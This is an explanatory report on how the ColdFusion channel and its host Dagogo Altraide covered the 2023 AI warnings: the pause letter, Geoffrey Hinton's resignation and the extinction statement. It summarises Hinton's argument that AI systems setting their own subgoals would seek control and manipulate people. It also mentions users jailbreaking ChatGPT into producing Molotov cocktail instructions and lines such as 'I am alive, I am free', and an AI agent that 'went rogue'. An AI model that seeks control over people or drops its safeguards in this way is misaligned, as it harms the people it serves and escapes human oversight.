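# ColdFusion and the 2023 warnings about AI: how Dagogo Altraide covered Geoffrey Hinton, the pause letter and extinction risk

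## What were the 2023 warnings about AI, and who is Dagogo Altraide?

Dagogo Altraide is an Australian video maker who runs ColdFusion, a YouTube channel of short documentaries on technology and business. His channel description offers viewers "the cutting edge of the world around us in a relaxed atmosphere". When the channel passed one million subscribers, the trade outlet Tubefilter (2017) described its videos as essays on the history of human advances, the biggest companies of the day and the gadgets likely to matter next. vidIQ's *ColdFusion YouTube Channel Stats* listed 5.06 million subscribers and 535 videos on 16 July 2025, and OutlierKit's *ColdFusion YouTube channel analysis* later listed 5.3 million subscribers and 578.5 million views.

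Altraide scripts, creates and narrates every video on this main channel himself. Through The Web was a looser weekly podcast on which he and Tawsif Akkas simply talked. Akkas had already interviewed him about his career for an earlier show, in *Getting 3 Millions Subscribers on YouTube focusing on Quality*. The difference between the formats matters when judging what Altraide thought, because a script contains what he chose to tell millions of people after research, while a podcast remark may be only a first reaction. He and Akkas discussed Geoffrey Hinton's warning in a podcast segment of under five minutes, and no documentary on the main channel appears to take its title from any of the 2023 warnings.

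Three warnings in spring 2023 brought the idea of an AI catastrophe to a general audience, though they were not all about the same danger. Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large-scale harm that humanity would survive. Most worries about existential risk concern systems that nobody had built in 2023. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match people across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence would far exceed them.

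### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023. The institute asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, an OpenAI model then about a week old, for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable, and it had to cover all the key developers. If the labs could not arrange it quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and outside experts would write shared safety rules, which independent auditors would check. Policymakers would set up regulators, track large pools of computing power and make developers liable for harm. Ordinary AI research could continue.

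The institute warned of the spread of propaganda and untruth, the loss of jobs ("including the fulfilling ones"), nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and "loss of control of our civilization". The letter covers both problems already visible in 2023 and existential ones, though its main text does not use the word "extinction".

The institute's page shows 31,810 signatures. Higher numbers circulated at the time, perhaps because the institute had not yet checked every signature. The letter leaked before its embargo ended, and pranksters added the names of people who had never signed.

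The letter quickly drew objections, and by 31 March the Future of Life Institute had answered the main ones in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Some readers thought the letter was free advertising for the labs because it took their grandest ambitions at face value. The institute replied that the labs were aiming at AGI and that no law of nature ruled it out, but added: "Perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this." Others asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. The institute suggested measuring power by the amount of computation in a training run, but didn't give a number.

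The institute's answer on foreign competition is its weakest. It wrote that six months is not long enough for other countries to catch up. But it had asked for *at least* six months, and it conceded in the same document that the rules it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer" than that. A pause short enough to preserve the leaders' advantage would therefore have been too short for its purpose.

The sharpest criticism came from people who study the harm AI already does. Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, whose paper on the dangers of large language models is the first one the letter cites, objected that the letter focused on imagined future minds and neglected what companies were doing to people now. The institute said that it cared about both and that the two concerns did not exclude each other. It listed discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power among the present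 harms.

Many of the signatories were closer to these critics than the headlines suggested. For *Why They're Worried*, a paper for an MIT course, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked 143 early signatories why they had signed. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. Almost nobody had signed with much hope of a real six-month pause, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong.

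Some people signed the letter to give developers an excuse to be careful. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought it "gives some cover to companies for being cautious", since no single company could slow down without falling behind the others. Other signatories wanted to reach regulators or get press coverage. In interviews, they mostly worried about present-day problems, including misinformation, unhealthy attachment to chatbots, lost jobs, the concentration of power in a few firms, and even environmental harm. But Benjamin Rosman, who runs a robotics laboratory in South Africa, feared a future in which "you only have one shot at getting something right", which is much closer to the existential argument.

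Struckman and Kupiec admit that their sample is small and self-selected. Still, it is enough to show that the tens of thousands of people who signed did not all expect human extinction.

### Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google

Hinton did not sign the pause letter, though people sometimes count him among its signatories. The New York Times (2023), in its 1 May article breaking the news of his resignation, reported that he had signed neither that letter nor a second one from leaders of an AI research society, because he did not want to criticise Google or other companies in public while he had his job. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, did sign the pause letter, as Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* records.

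People took Hinton's warning seriously because he had helped invent the technology. He began working on neural networks, mathematical systems that learn skills by analysing data, as a graduate student in 1972, when few researchers believed in them. In 2012 he and two students in Toronto built one that learned to recognise common objects in photographs. Google bought their company for $44 million, and in 2018 he shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. At 75 he told the reporter Cade Metz that a part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it.

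Metz wrote that Hinton had quit so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI. Hinton thought readers could take this to mean that he had left to attack Google, so he corrected it on Twitter the same day. He wrote that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers without considering the effect on Google, which he said had behaved very responsibly. When others used the correction to call the newspaper garbage, he said he was "just correcting a nuance", according to the fact-checking site Truth or Fiction.

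Hinton described several near-term worries to The New York Times, none of which requires a machine smarter than a person. He worried that false photos, videos and text would flood the internet until the average person would "not be able to know what is true anymore", and that chatbots would in time replace paralegals, personal assistants, translators and others who do routine work. He also could not see how to stop bad actors from using the technology for bad things, which for him included "robot soldiers".

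Hinton's long-term worry was about machines smarter than people. He had believed they were 30 to 50 years away or more, but he no longer did. In another interview that week, which Fortune (2023) quotes, he said he had "suddenly switched" his views and now thought AI was very close to human intelligence and would go far beyond it.

Hinton explained the switch at a conference two days after the *Times* article. Brown covered the talk for MIT in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. Hinton argued that large language models have far fewer connections than a human brain, yet contain perhaps a thousand times as much knowledge as any one person. A developer can also run many copies of the same model on different machines, and "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it." A physicist, by contrast, has to teach quantum mechanics to other people slowly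 and painfully. A model can also learn from more cases than a person could see in a career, like a doctor who has seen 100 million patients and notices trends that a colleague with a thousand would miss.

Hinton then explained how the goals of machines that know more than people could make them dangerous. Sooner or later, he said, someone will let these systems set their own subgoals, the intermediate aims on the way to completing a task a person has given them. Having more control helps with almost any task, so a capable system would soon adopt control as a subgoal. It could gain control without hands or weapons, because a system that had read every novel and all of Machiavelli could manipulate people into acting for it without their noticing. At worst, he said, humanity might be "just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence".

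The claims about copying and scale describe how the technology works and are hard to dispute. The claim about control was a prediction, which Hinton supported in May 2023 with reasoning rather than an experiment. Many experts, including his own students and colleagues, told The New York Times that the threat was hypothetical.

Hinton had no remedy either. He told Metz that labs should not scale their systems up further until they understood whether they could control them, which is close to what the pause letter demanded. But he thought it naive to expect companies or countries to stop, given the competition between Google and Microsoft and between the United States and China. No one could verify an agreement the way inspectors can with nuclear weapons, because companies and governments could work on AI in secret. His only hope was that rivals might cooperate to prevent an AI takeover, since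 it would be bad for everyone.

### The extinction statement

Hinton did sign the next warning, and his name is listed first. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released the *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. Its single sentence reads that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center explained in a preamble that experts found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a short text would let them show one another and the public how many shared that concern.

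The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement gives no mechanism, date or policy, so people could sign it even if they thought extinction very unlikely or disagreed with each other about what to do. That probably helps to explain who signed. After Hinton and Bengio, the list includes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who head labs that the Future of Life Institute had asked to stop. Bill Gates also signed, as did professors who study climate and nuclear weapons. In its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the Center noted that Meta's leaders had not signed. It also confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, and so avoided the false names that had appeared on the pause letter.

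Critics responded that talk of extinction drew attention away from harms AI was already causing. The philosopher Seth Lazar and the computer scientists Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan argued that the greater danger came from the people who control the technology, and that institutions able to deal with today's harms would also be the best preparation for new ones. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, had tried to head off this criticism in the center's press release by describing malicious use and misinformation as immediate risks that the world had to handle alongside extinction risk, but the one-sentence statement people signed mentions neither.

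Three years later, Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind, one of the signatories, told Fortune (2026) that the chance of extinction is "not zero" and that anything more exact would be guessing, but that it would be irresponsible not to discuss it.

### Where the warnings stand

Hinton has been more willing to give a number. In a BBC interview in September 2026, he called 10% a "not unreasonable" estimate of the chance that AI wipes out humanity, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). A Chinese account of the same interview, 凤凰网科技's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), reports that he added that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate, and that the danger may now be ten years away or less. His earlier range was 10% to 20%, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes him calling such figures "just making a wild guess". The Future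 of Life Institute has gone from asking for a pause to asking for a ban. Its 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which it lists with 134,015 signatures, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do so safely and controllably, and strong public support.

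## How did ColdFusion report the warnings in 2023?

Altraide covered two of the three warnings, both on his podcast. He and Akkas talked about the pause letter for a little over 16 minutes and about Hinton for just under five. On the main channel, he released seven videos about AI between February and May 2023 but named none of the warnings in their titles or descriptions. No transcript of these episodes or videos has surfaced, so his topics are known, and often how long he spent on them, but mostly not what he said or whether he agreed.

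### The podcast

The pause letter was the main topic of Through The Web's episode *The POPE GOT US, A Letter to Pause AI, Twitter's Verification Mess*. The chapter "Open Letter to halt AI development" runs from 27:05 to 43:29, which is about a quarter of the episode and more than twice as long as any other chapter.

The hosts discussed the letter right after spending six minutes on a fake photograph of the Pope made with the image generator Midjourney. Judging by the episode's title, the picture had fooled them too. Fake content was among the Future of Life Institute's worries, so Altraide and Akkas had a good example to use. The sixteen minutes they spent on the letter were enough to cover the institute's demands and the main objections to them, but the chapter title doesn't show whether they did that or mostly talked about the famous people who signed.

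Over the next few weeks they mostly talked about more immediate problems. In Through The Web's *INSANE AI Phone Scams, Elon's Everything App, Airpods or iPods* they spent almost nine minutes on phone scams and four on replacing your friends in a group chat with AI. In Through The Web's *AGI and the Future, Snap AI Negative Reviews, Meta's Stock U-Turn, Grimes* they spent five minutes on an AI election advertisement and possible regulation, and five on companies laying off staff in anticipation of AI.

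The longest chapter of that last episode, though, was "How will AGI change us?", at ten and a half minutes, and it was the nearest they came to the long-term worry before Hinton spoke up. The title implies that AGI will arrive, which plenty of people doubted in 2023, but an answer could be about work or education as easily as human extinction. They then spent three minutes on how ColdFusion had affected Altraide's cynicism. AI was not necessarily the ca‌use, since he had also spent that spring making videos about the Adani scandal, Albania's pyramid schemes and the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank.

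Through The Web's hosts put Hinton first in the title of *Godfather of AI is SCARED, IBM Replacing Workers, Hollywood Writers Strike, Vice*, using his popular nickname, but spent only a few minutes of the roughly 44-minute episode on him. His chapter, "Godfather of AI says AI is bad", came after three minutes on Altraide's trip to Brisbane and ended at 07:49.

That label summarizes Hinton's position poorly, because he had named particular dangers rather than condemning AI as such. "Scared" is closer. In a conversation that the University of Toronto published, he described himself as "just sounding the alarm" about existential threats and the possibility that the world could lose control of the technology. But podcasters write labels to attract clicks, and the two hosts may have been far more careful in the episode itself.

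ColdFusion had under five minutes, which was enough time to say who Hinton was and list his worries, but it would have been hard to fit in his reasoning about shared learning and control. It is unknown whether ColdFusion tried to do so, or whether it gave his reasons for leaving Google correctly.

The hosts then discussed IBM replacing workers with AI (five and a half minutes), the Hollywood writers' strike (six minutes) and whether "AI Generated" content would change anything (eleven minutes). Together these chapters take up about half the episode. Hinton had warned about both jobs and fake content, so the hosts gave his near-term worries plenty of time, even if they didn't present them as his. They spent at most five minutes on his long-term worry and the story of his resignation combined.

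Through The Web's late May episode, *Biggest THREAT to Humanity, Fake AI Pentagon Image, Hype Cycle, Sam Altman*, may contain the missing coverage of extinction risk. The hosts spent nearly seven minutes on the "Biggest Threat to Humanity", between a chapter on the "AI Hype Cycle" and one on Chinese "GriefBots", chatbots that imitate the dead. That position suggests the threat was AI, but the chapter list doesn't name it, and the hosts change subject abruptly throughout the episode.

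Even if Altraide and Akkas did mean AI, they may not have been talking about the extinction statement. They also covered a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon and Ron DeSantis launching his presidential campaign on Twitter. Both happened in the week before the Center for AI Safety published the statement on 30 May, so they may well have recorded the episode before then.

They had other chances in June but do not seem to have taken them. They rushed out Through The Web's *Apple has Cracked the Code with Vision Pro* (2023) to react to Apple's new headset. In a later June episode of Through The Web, they spent two and a half minutes on a story that a military drone had killed its operator in a simulated test, which the US Air Force denied running. They then spent 58 seconds on the "AI Paperclip Problem", a standard thought experiment about how AI could cause extinction, in which an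 AI pursues the harmless goal of making paperclips until it has used up everything else, including people. That was enough time to describe the problem but not to evaluate it. Their show notes don't link to the extinction statement.

### The main channel

*ColdFusion*, a volunteer-maintained list on TheTVDB, has 37 main-channel episodes for 2023. None of the titles or descriptions mentions Hinton, the pause letter or the extinction statement. Four episodes have no description, but their titles are about an old electric car, YouTube's new chief executive, the Chinese property company Evergrande and the race to the Moon, so they are unlikely to discuss the warnings.

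Altraide had not lost interest in AI. He released 14 videos from February to May, and half of them were about it:

| Date (2023) | Title | Subject, according to the description |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February | Google Panics Over ChatGPT [The AI Wars Have Begun] | Why ChatGPT threatens Google, and Google's response |
| 9 February | Google Embarrasses Themselves (A.I. War Is Heating Up) | The "A.I. war" between Microsoft and Google |
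| 20 February | ChatGPT Has A Serious Problem | Political bias, and the odd behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot |
| 27 March | AI is Evolving Faster Than You Think [GPT-4 and beyond] | GPT-4, Google Bard, Midjourney v5 and "talk of AGI from Microsoft" |
| 20 April | AI is Evolving Faster Than You Think Pt. 2 (Art and Beyond) | AutoGPT, a fake AI Drake, AI art and copyright law |
| 18 May | Google Strikes Back (The AI Wars) | Google's AI announcements at its developer conference |
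| 30 May | Who is the Man Behind ChatGPT? [Sam Altman] | Altman's life, philosophy and legacy |

Most of these videos came out too early to cover any of the three warnings. Altraide released the February videos before the first warning appeared. The pause letter is dated 22 March, but newspapers only began to report it about a week later, so he had probably finished the 27 March video without seeing it. He could have discussed the letter in the three remaining videos, and Hinton in two of them. He could hardly have included the extinction statement in the Altman profile, because he released it on the day the statement came out.

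A description can also leave out much of what a video covers. Altraide described "ChatGPT Has A Serious Problem" in one sentence, but Video Highlight's automated summary of the video lists about a dozen topics that he didn't mention there, including BuzzFeed's journalists and a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016. He could have spent several minutes of an April video on the pause letter without mentioning it in the description. The descriptions do show what he thought would make people watch, and that evidently didn't include the warnings.

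The second part of "AI is Evolving Faster Than You Think" was Altraide's first AI video after the letter. TheTVDB's *AI is Evolving Faster Than You Think Pt. 2 (Art and Beyond)* (2023) gives its length as 23 minutes, and the description mentions AutoGPT, a program that has GPT-4 break a goal into smaller tasks and work through them with little supervision. Two weeks later, Hinton based his argument about control on systems that set their own subgoals. Altraide was therefore showing a general audience an early, clumsy version of what worried Hinton. It is unknown whether he treated it as a danger or a novelty, but his other topics were a fake Drake and copyright, which are problems for artists and record companies rather than threats to human survival.

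The 18 May video is the more surprising omission, because it was Altraide's first AI video after Hinton left Google, and it was about Google. In the description, he promises to show how the company answered "the market pressures from Microsoft and OpenAI". A copy of the video's page, ColdFusion's *Google Strikes Back (The AI Wars)* (2023), shows 750,833 views. One viewer objected to a photo-editing demonstration in the introduction because such tools make it easy to produce pictures "that don't reflect reality". Another disliked big technology companies running AI that checks facts. None of the twenty or so comments on the page mentions Hinton or extinction. That proves little about the script, but if the video had dwelt on Hinton's resignation, at least one commenter would probably have mentioned it.

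### Did the "AI wars" explain the danger?

Altraide chose war as his theme in February, well before the warnings, and kept it in May. The theme made some sense, because competition was central to the warnings, both for Hinton and for some of the people who signed the pause letter. A video about the race could have explained part of the problem. To explain the rest, Altraide would have had to say what companies give up to go faster, and who suffers if something goes wrong.

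The first video in the series does not seem to have covered the warnings. The automated summary in TwinMind's *Google Panics Over ChatGPT [The AI Wars Have Begun]* outlines an 18-minute business story. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, compared with nine months for TikTok. Microsoft put another $10 billion into OpenAI. Google, which made about 60% of its revenue from search advertising, declared an emergency and called back its founders, who had stepped down in 2019.

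Safety comes up in this story mainly as something that slowed Google down. TwinMind lists the company's "safety-first approach" among its strategic challenges, next to an antitrust lawsuit and 12,000 layoffs. Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI partly over safety, appears as a company with a product similar to ChatGPT and a $300 million investment from Google. This is reasonable business reporting, and Google was losing ground because of its caution. But a viewer wouldn't learn why anyone might want Google to be cautious.

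At least one viewer took it that way. In *The A.I.War*, a blog post from February 2023, Kolotyluk (2023) recommended the video and described the threat as one to Google's hold on search and its advertising profits. He thought it was too early to understand the wilder threats the media were imagining, though he added his own worries about bias and about chatbots that draw personal information out of people. A commenter on the 18 May video went further, writing that "the battle between the two companies ultimately just helps out the average person". This is close to the opposite of what Hinton and the Future of Life Institute were arguing. One blog post and one comment can't represent an audience of hundreds of thousands, but both are natural responses to a story about two companies fighting over customers.

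Altraide could explain a danger when he made it the subject of a video, as he did with chatbot bias on 20 February. Video Highlight's summary of the video is rough, with "quips" in place of a political quiz, but the argument is clear enough. A chatbot gives people one blended answer instead of a search engine's list of pages to compare, so if that answer leans one way, they may never see the other side. Altraide reported that ChatGPT had taken four political tests and come out left-leaning and slightly libertarian. He suggested that this came from the text OpenAI had trained it on and the researchers who had rated its early answers. He also gave examples of plain discrimination, including a formula ChatGPT wrote that rated airline passengers as riskier if they had visited Syria, Iraq, Afghanistan or North Korea.

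Altraide was concerned with bias and fairness, and proposed that AI companies open their data and training process to independent reviewers and take more care over where the data comes from. A month later, the Future of Life Institute also asked for independent checks, but wanted auditors to look at safety as a whole.

In the same video, Altraide came closer to the stranger fears about AI. He described how the reporter Kevin Roose had tested Bing's new chatbot and found it moody, needy and prone to talking about love. He compared it to Microsoft's earlier chatbot Tay, which internet trolls had gotten to make offensive statements within a day. Microsoft had failed to control both systems. As far as the summary shows, Altraide treated these as unsettling stories and then returned to bias, without asking what the same failure would mean in a more capable system. He did tell viewers that they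 were at the start of an "inflection point" in human history.

His other theme that spring was speed, which brought him closer to the concerns of the pause letter. In the 27 March description he promised "the two weeks that changed the world". The technology newsletter Platformer also started from the speed of AI's progress in *The AI industry really should slow down a little*. Its writer thought that AI might soon change faster than society could absorb, and concluded that a short pause was a minor thing to ask, despite having little patience for Elon Musk, the letter's best-known supporter. Altraide's descriptions mention the speed and then list new products. Even AGI appears at the end of such a list, after an image generator. He was probably referring to a paper in which Microsoft researchers claimed to see "sparks" of it in GPT-4.

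Platformer also criticised technology journalism for concentrating on innovation and immediate disruption, and for being less good at thinking about how a technology might change society. That criticism fits the titles on Altraide's main channel well, but it fits the podcast less well, because he and Akkas spent 16 minutes there on whether to halt AI development and another ten on AGI. He seems to have been more willing to discuss the large questions on the podcast than to make a documentary about them.

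Altraide's profile of Altman, which TheTVDB's *Who is the Man Behind ChatGPT?* (2023) lists at 21 minutes, turned from companies to character. He wrote in the description that he had covered OpenAI since 2017, that its breakthroughs had come "right out of the gate", and that only time would tell whether Altman would be a hero or a villain. This is more guarded than most profiles of successful founders. It also fits the view of critics such as Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, who were more worried about the people controlling AI than about the machines. But it fits poorly with the statement Altman had just signed, because Hinton's argument about control would apply to OpenAI's systems even if Altman turned out to be a hero.

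## Which AI dangers did Altraide stress before and after the warnings?

Altraide told viewers about the dangers of AI three months before the pause letter. He released "It's Time to Pay Attention to A.I. (ChatGPT and Beyond)" on 16 December 2022, about two weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. In his description, reproduced in TheTVDB's *It’s Time to Pay Attention to A.I. (ChatGPT and Beyond)* (2022), he promised to look at "the consequences" of being able to talk to a computer about anything. The video is the best evidence of what worried him before the three warnings.

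### What worried him in December 2022

Altraide was mostly impressed. According to TwinMind's *It’s Time to Pay Attention to A.I. (ChatGPT and Beyond)*, an automated summary of the 26-minute video, he thought ChatGPT could make one person as productive as ten. He described it tidying emails for someone who struggled to write, disputing a parking fine and drawing up a diet. He also passed on Sam Altman's advice that students and founders should join a company like OpenAI or build something of their own in the field.

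Many of his darker examples involved misuse. ChatGPT had found weaknesses that a thief could have exploited in an Ethereum smart contract, a program that holds and moves cryptocurrency. Someone had built a fake New York Times website with full articles that ChatGPT wrote from tweets. Other users had got around OpenAI's rules and obtained instructions for a Molotov cocktail. Altraide concluded, in TwinMind's wording, that the system was "too open-ended to control all possibilities".

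The strangest example was "kernel mode", a trick that users said "unchained" the chatbot. ChatGPT then produced the line "I am alive, I am free, I am powerful" and a statement that no ethical rules bound it. This was the closest the video came to a story about machines taking over. But language models tend to follow the lead of their prompts, so these lines were weak evidence that ChatGPT wanted anything. Hinton's argument about control, five months later, didn't depend on chatbots' descriptions of themselves.

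Altraide was also worried about jobs. Translators had already felt the effects of AI, artists were panicking, and he expected office workers to be next. He thought AI would assist them at first, and that companies would later need fewer of them. He mentioned OpenAI's experiment with universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone, as one possible response.

Altraide discussed regulation in China, where the government was about to require official approval and clear labels for AI-generated content. He found the rules heavy-handed but agreed with the labels, because he believed people should know when they are looking at something made by AI. He thought governments in general were too slow to control software.

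Neither TwinMind's summary nor Summify's *It's Time to Pay Attention to A.I. (ChatGPT and Beyond)*, a second automated summary, mentions extinction or people losing control of future systems. No transcript has surfaced, and a summary can easily omit a sentence or two, so Altraide may have mentioned the idea briefly. He is unlikely to have spent a whole segment on it, because TwinMind's summary includes details as minor as ChatGPT's claim that a kilogram of beef weighs more than a kilogram of compressed air. Altraide had therefore already covered two of the worries in the pause letter, false content and lost jobs, but probably not the possibility that nonhuman minds might replace people.

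His views before 2022 are harder to establish. His 2019 book *New Thinking* is about science and technology that changed the world, and its subtitle runs from Einstein to artificial intelligence. He also discussed AI and the future with the broadcaster Dave Graveline, but Graveline's show, Into Tomorrow, lists only the topic of the interview. When he looked back in 2023 on his early coverage of OpenAI, he mentioned the company's breakthroughs but no danger.

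### Three questions about hype

After the warnings, Altraide made more and more videos about whether AI deserved its reputation. The public mood moved the same way. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) describes how people went from hearing about extinction to using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties, and "just stopped talking about the end of the world".

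People who call AI "hype" may mean that the products don't work as sold, or that the companies selling them will never make enough money. Either could be true even if future systems could escape human control, the possibility Hinton raised. In *The AI Bubble is Bursting*, the novelist Hugh Howey similarly distinguishes between a collapse in AI investment, the end of the hype and the disappearance of AI. He compares AI to early electricity, which was unreliable and caused fires, but people kept it because it was so useful.

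The table shows which of these questions Altraide appears to have covered in his main AI videos, based on descriptions, summaries and, in one case, only a title.

| Date | Video | Do products work as sold? | Does the business pay? | Could future systems escape control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 December 2022 | It's Time to Pay Attention to A.I. | Yes | Yes | No sign |
| 27 November 2023 | The Entire OpenAI Chaos Explained | No sign | No sign | Perhaps, through a rumour about AGI |
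| 15 April 2024 | AI Deception | Yes | Perhaps | No sign |
| 19 September 2024 | Are we all wrong about AI? | Yes | No sign | No sign |
| 30 December 2024 | Inside OpenAI's Turbulent Year | No sign | Perhaps | No sign |
| 28 April 2025 | AI is Making You Dumber | Yes | No sign | A passing mention at most |
| 8 July 2025 | Builder.ai | Yes | Yes | No sign |
| 30 September 2025 | Replacing Humans with AI is Going Horribly Wrong | Yes | Perhaps | No sign |
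| 7 November 2025 | Are We Really Ready for AI Coding? | Probably | Unknown | Unknown |
| 13 February 2026 | AI Fails at 96% of Jobs | Yes | No sign | No sign |
| 21 February 2026 | OpenAI is Suddenly in Trouble | Yes | Yes | Only whether AGI is near |
| 31 March 2026 | How The Internet's Favourite AI Employee Went Rogue | Yes | No sign | Perhaps |

### Do the products work?

In his TheTVDB description of *AI Deception* (2024), Altraide asks whether AI is "one big scam" and answers that the truth is "somewhere in the middle". He says AI had made useful contributions, but the hype had harmed the technology industry.

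Five months later he made a video about AI's useful contributions. Recall's *Are We All Wrong About AI?* (2024), another automated summary, covers Nvidia's software that speeds up a step in chipmaking, a project to map Australia's surviving kelp forests, better artificial limbs and a tool for diagnosing heart disease in children. Researchers at Microsoft had also used AI to sift 23.6 million candidate materials and built a battery with 70% less lithium. Altraide closed by saying he hoped viewers would now be less likely to see AI negatively. The summary starts almost five minutes into the video, so he may have discussed people's fears in the opening.

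The same video included an offer of a free career guide from "8000 hours". This almost certainly meant 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice and treats AI as one of the greatest threats to humanity's future. So in a video meant to improve AI's image, Altraide was probably promoting an organisation that took the 2023 warnings very seriously. This doesn't show that he shared its views, and Recall mentions only the careers advice.

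By April 2025 Altraide was worried about the effects of relying too much on AI. ColdFusion's *AI is Making You Dumber. Here's Why* (2025) rests on the premise that AI is "the first technology to do the thinking for us". Massa Medi's article *Is AI Making Us Dumber?*, the fullest account of the video, retells it in Medi's own words. Altraide began by imagining a 2035 in which AI writes every office email and presentation. He compared this to satellite navigation, which had weakened heavy users' spatial memory without their noticing. A survey of more than 600 people had found that heavy users of AI handed over their decisions and became worse at judging the answers.

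Altraide's most serious example was the 2023 arrest of Portia Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant. Detroit police arrested her for robbery because facial recognition software had matched her to an old photograph. She suffered dehydration and labour complications before prosecutors dropped the case. The police caused the harm by trusting the software's mistaken match. This was also a loss of human control, though a small one that people could reverse by checking the software's work. Altraide similarly recommended that people learn the basic skills first, as teachers had argued about calculators in the 1980s, and then use AI as a companion.

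Hinton appears in Medi's retelling, two years after the podcast segment about him, but as an authority on AI's weaknesses. Medi quotes him calling ChatGPT "an idiot savant" that can't tell truth from lies, because its training data is inconsistent and it predicts what somebody might say next. Summify's *Is AI Making Us Dumber?* includes the same point about lacking a consistent view of the world but doesn't name Hinton, so Medi is the only source for the quotation. Medi is also the only source for a passing phrase near the end about "hypothetical AI overlords", which may not be Altraide's wording.

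If he did use the quotation, viewers heard only part of what Hinton thought. Hinton could believe both that ChatGPT was unreliable and that its successors would be dangerous. By June 2026 he was even arguing that when a model reasons its way to a conclusion that contradicts something it already believes, it can learn from the contradiction (Fortune, 2026). Systems such as AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go, had improved in a similar way once they could generate their own training data.

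No other reference to Hinton turns up in Altraide's work from 2025 or 2026. TheTVDB lists 34 titled main-channel videos for 2025, and none of the titles mentions him, superintelligence or human extinction.

The rest of his 2025 videos about AI products were mostly about disappointment. In July, Altraide (2025), in *Builder.ai*, promised "a tale of lies and deceptive marketing" that had cost investors billions. In September he covered companies that had replaced staff with AI too quickly. Some of them regretted it, according to his description in TheTVDB's *Replacing Humans with AI is Going Horribly Wrong* (2025). His sources, copied in a post titled *Why Companies Are Regretting Laying off Humans for AI*, include a report on Taco Bell rethinking its use of voice AI at drive-throughs. In 2022 he had expected AI to take office jobs, and by 2025 he was also warning employers that it might do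 those jobs badly.

He took this further in February 2026 with a video titled "AI Fails at 96% of Jobs", about a study that compared people and AI on paid work. He accepts in the video's description, preserved in TheTVDB's *AI Fails at 96% of Jobs (New Study)* (2026), that AI may be one of the century's most transformative technologies, "but just not yet". That claim is about timing and doesn't address what happens once AI can do the work.

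### Can the companies make money?

Altraide doubted the economics of AI from the start. In the December 2022 video he estimated that one ChatGPT answer cost about five cents, so answering Google's 8.5 billion daily searches with ChatGPT would cost $425 million a day.

He returned to the subject in a video eight days after the one on jobs. TheTVDB's *OpenAI is Suddenly in Trouble* (2026) describes a company with growing competition, departing talent and losses in the tens of billions. According to Summify's *OpenAI is Suddenly in Trouble*, OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion in 2026 and had promised to spend more than $1 trillion on infrastructure over eight years, while taking in about $13 billion in recurring revenue. ChatGPT's market share had fallen from about 86% to 65% in a year. Altraide also questioned whether people could trust Altman, whom insiders accused of misleading board members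 before they fired him in 2023.

Summify also lists "How to lose $35 Billion Dollars Betting on AI", "Why Building AI Data Centres Isn't Working Anymore" and "The AI Industry is a Complete Mess". It gives no dates for them, but they appear to be from 2026. The first two are evidently about money and construction. "The AI Industry is a Complete Mess" runs for 22 minutes, and its title is too broad to show what it covers.

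### Could AI disappoint and still be dangerous?

Altraide came close to discussing future systems in November 2023, after OpenAI's board fired Altman and took him back within days. In a description on TheTVDB, he wrote that the most interesting rumour about the affair concerned Q*, "a human level (AGI) project". None of his other descriptions there between the extinction statement and July 2025 mentions AGI. He called the rumour interesting rather than frightening, although the video may have been more cautious. A year later, in his TheTVDB description of *Inside OpenAI's Turbulent Year* (2024), he listed a whistleblower's death, senior departures and a "promising breakthrough" as the events of OpenAI's year.

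His 30-minute video on OpenClaw has the title closest to Hinton's fear. OpenClaw is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks instead of only answering questions. In TheTVDB's *How The Internet’s Favourite AI Employee Went Rogue* (2026), Altraide describes the affair as proof that such systems "can be the future but also a huge disaster". "Rogue" could mean that the agent resisted its user or only that it did a job badly. Either would have let him explain why giving goals to a machine can go wrong, but the description doesn't show whether he did.

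Doubts about products and profits are relevant to this fear, but they can't settle it. If OpenAI went bankrupt, its rivals could carry on. Altraide reported that its customers were moving to Google and that Chinese developers were releasing competing models. A collapse in investment might slow the whole field down, but it wouldn't solve the problem of controlling a more capable system. A system that fails at most jobs can also be unsafe, since an unreliable agent can do damage as soon as someone gives it access to something important.

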